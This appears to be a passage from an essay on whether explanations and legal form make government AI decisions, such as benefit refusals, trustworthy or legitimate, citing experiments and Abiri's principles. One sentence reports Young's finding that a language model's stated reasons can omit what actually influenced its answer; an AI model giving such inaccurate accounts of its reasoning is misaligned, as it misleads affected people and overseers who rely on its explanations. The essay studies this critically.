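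Studies most consistently find that people trust a decision more if it comes with an explanation. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared explanation with mere access to the algorithm in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanation had the stronger effect on trust, and part of that effect extended to the human decision-maker, but the results differed between the scenarios.

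Fang, Zhou and Chen repeated the experiment in China (*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, 2025). Explanation again increased trust, but this time so did access, which had mattered little in the original study. Both mattered more where officials had more discretion. FORRT's online record of replications lists the outcome as mixed (*Explaining Why the Computer Says No*).

Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argued in 2020 that giving reasons for AI decisions might be enough for people to accept them, even without full transparency. They distinguish transparency about the process, which could mean publishing code, data and officials' discussions, from transparency about the rationale. To be transparent about the rationale, officials would publicly justify the system's goals, the system would explain each decision in ordinary language, and people would know who was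 responsible.

They think full transparency could even reduce acceptance. Few people can find what they need in a mass of code and data, and suspicious readers may think the real code is somewhere else. Officials who deliberate in public may avoid asking basic questions for fear of looking stupid. A short statement of reasons avoids these problems. For example, a bank's system could tell a customer how much collateral she needs and how often borrowers with less have defaulted. They would still let auditors and researchers examine the system, and they acknowledge that their argument relies on many assumptions.

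Officials may write whatever reasons sound best. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht respond to this concern with Daniel Naurin's research on lobbyists in the European Union, who had to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. That offers some reassurance about people, but Young's experiments show that the text a language model gives the user can omit what actually influenced its answer.

In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) showed people a mock version of a real Dutch police system in two representative survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants. Every kind of explanation they tested increased trust. In the first experiment, explanations also made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's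 effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a false explanation might increase trust as much as a true one.

In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 93% agreed when told the person had "to make copies", which is no reason at all. With a longer job, the empty reason made no difference. Losing housing benefit matters far more than waiting for a photocopier, so claimants would probably notice an empty reason, although they would find it harder to notice a false one.

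A city could test whether its explanations help people recognize wrong decisions or merely pacify them. Suppose an AI agent refuses 1,000 claims, 700 rightly and 300 wrongly. When the city sends one version of the letter explaining the refusal, 90% of both groups accept the decision. When it sends another version, 85% of the people rightly refused accept it, but only 30% of those wrongly refused do.

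| | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly refused claimants who accept | 630 | 595 |
| Wrongly refused claimants who accept | 270 | 90 |
| All who accept | 900 | 685 |

A city that wanted the highest acceptance would choose the first letter, but the second is much better for claimants because it helps 180 more of them see that something has gone wrong. Most experiments on explanation can't detect this difference because they measure whether trust rises, not whether it rises in the right cases.

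### Legitimacy as recognition

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its holder uses it rightfully. He separates this from alignment, which concerns whether a system safely pursues the right objectives. Social media is his main example of how the two can differ. Platforms made it far easier to publish and organise, but people still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for public speech. People could question the power of a perfectly benevolent AI in the same way.

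Abiri argues that law can't produce this recognition by decree but can make it more likely, and he proposes three principles:

- **Integration:** the rules for an AI system should come from bodies that people already regard as entitled to make rules. The council, and not the developer, would decide at a public meeting whether family transfers count as income.
- **Familiarity:** officials should present rules and reasons in forms people know and can learn to use. The city could keep a plain-language rulebook in one place, with a dated list of changes, and check whether ordinary claimants can use it to predict what the agent will do.
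- **Contestation:** people should get an impartial second look, with short published deadlines, and silence from the city shouldn't automatically count as a refusal.

These proposals are sensible, and the experiments give some support to the last two. The problem is using recognition as the standard for legitimacy. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that people in China saw policies as more legitimate if they had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship. If legitimacy is recognition, then giving censorship a legal form made it more legitimate.

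Abiri thinks that legitimacy built on form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, and he warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations hold consultations that give nobody a voice. But he says these consultations reduce legitimacy when people recognise them as theatre. A sham consultation that fooled everyone would then do no harm to legitimacy, though it seems worse than one that people see through. To explain why it is worse, he would need a standard other than what people believe.

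Stone and Mittelstadt argue that such a standard has to come first. People who believe a power is rightful believe it meets some condition, but researchers can survey that belief without learning what the condition is or whether the power meets it. Stone and Mittelstadt, who name Waldman and Martin among the researchers who focus on belief, think belief is at best a rough guide to legitimacy and is least reliable for automated systems.

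The experiments partly support this. Participants gave higher ratings when there was an overseer, even one who corrected no errors, and an explanation with nothing useful in it might also raise ratings. But they gave lower ratings when programs made more mistakes and when they learned that people couldn't challenge the programs' decisions. People respond to things that matter as well as to appearances, so their judgements are useful as long as nobody treats them as final.

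### From ratings to assent

When a participant gives an agent six out of seven, her answer is at most evidence of hypothetical consent, not actual consent. The value of that evidence depends heavily on whom researchers ask. According to the Max Planck Society, people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers reward them for realistic estimates. Officials who try to imagine what claimants would accept may make the same mistake.

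A survey of the whole city could hide claimants' disapproval. If 100 of 1,000 residents are claimants, and 20% of claimants and 70% of everyone else approve of the agent, the city can report 65% approval. That figure is of some use in judging whether the public has authorised the agent, though a survey is no substitute for a vote. It is a poor guide to whether the people whose rent depends on the agent would agree to it.

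Reasonable acceptability depends even less on average opinion. Under Scanlon's test, one claimant's objection to losing her home by mistake can outweigh the approval of everyone who would save two euros. An unpopular agent may still pass the test. If people reject an accurate agent only because it is a machine, Woods would call that a bias, and it may not be a reasonable ground for refusing the agent.

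Researchers can find objections and check whether they survive better information. A city could ask claimants for their judgement before and after showing them its agent's actual error rates, which groups bear most of the errors and how often appeals succeed. It should also ask for their reasons, which a slider can't record. On Williams's principle, approval that lasted would be harder to dismiss as something the city had produced by controlling what people knew. If people with irregular wages stopped approving once they saw the error rate for their group, the city would have found an objection it has to answer.
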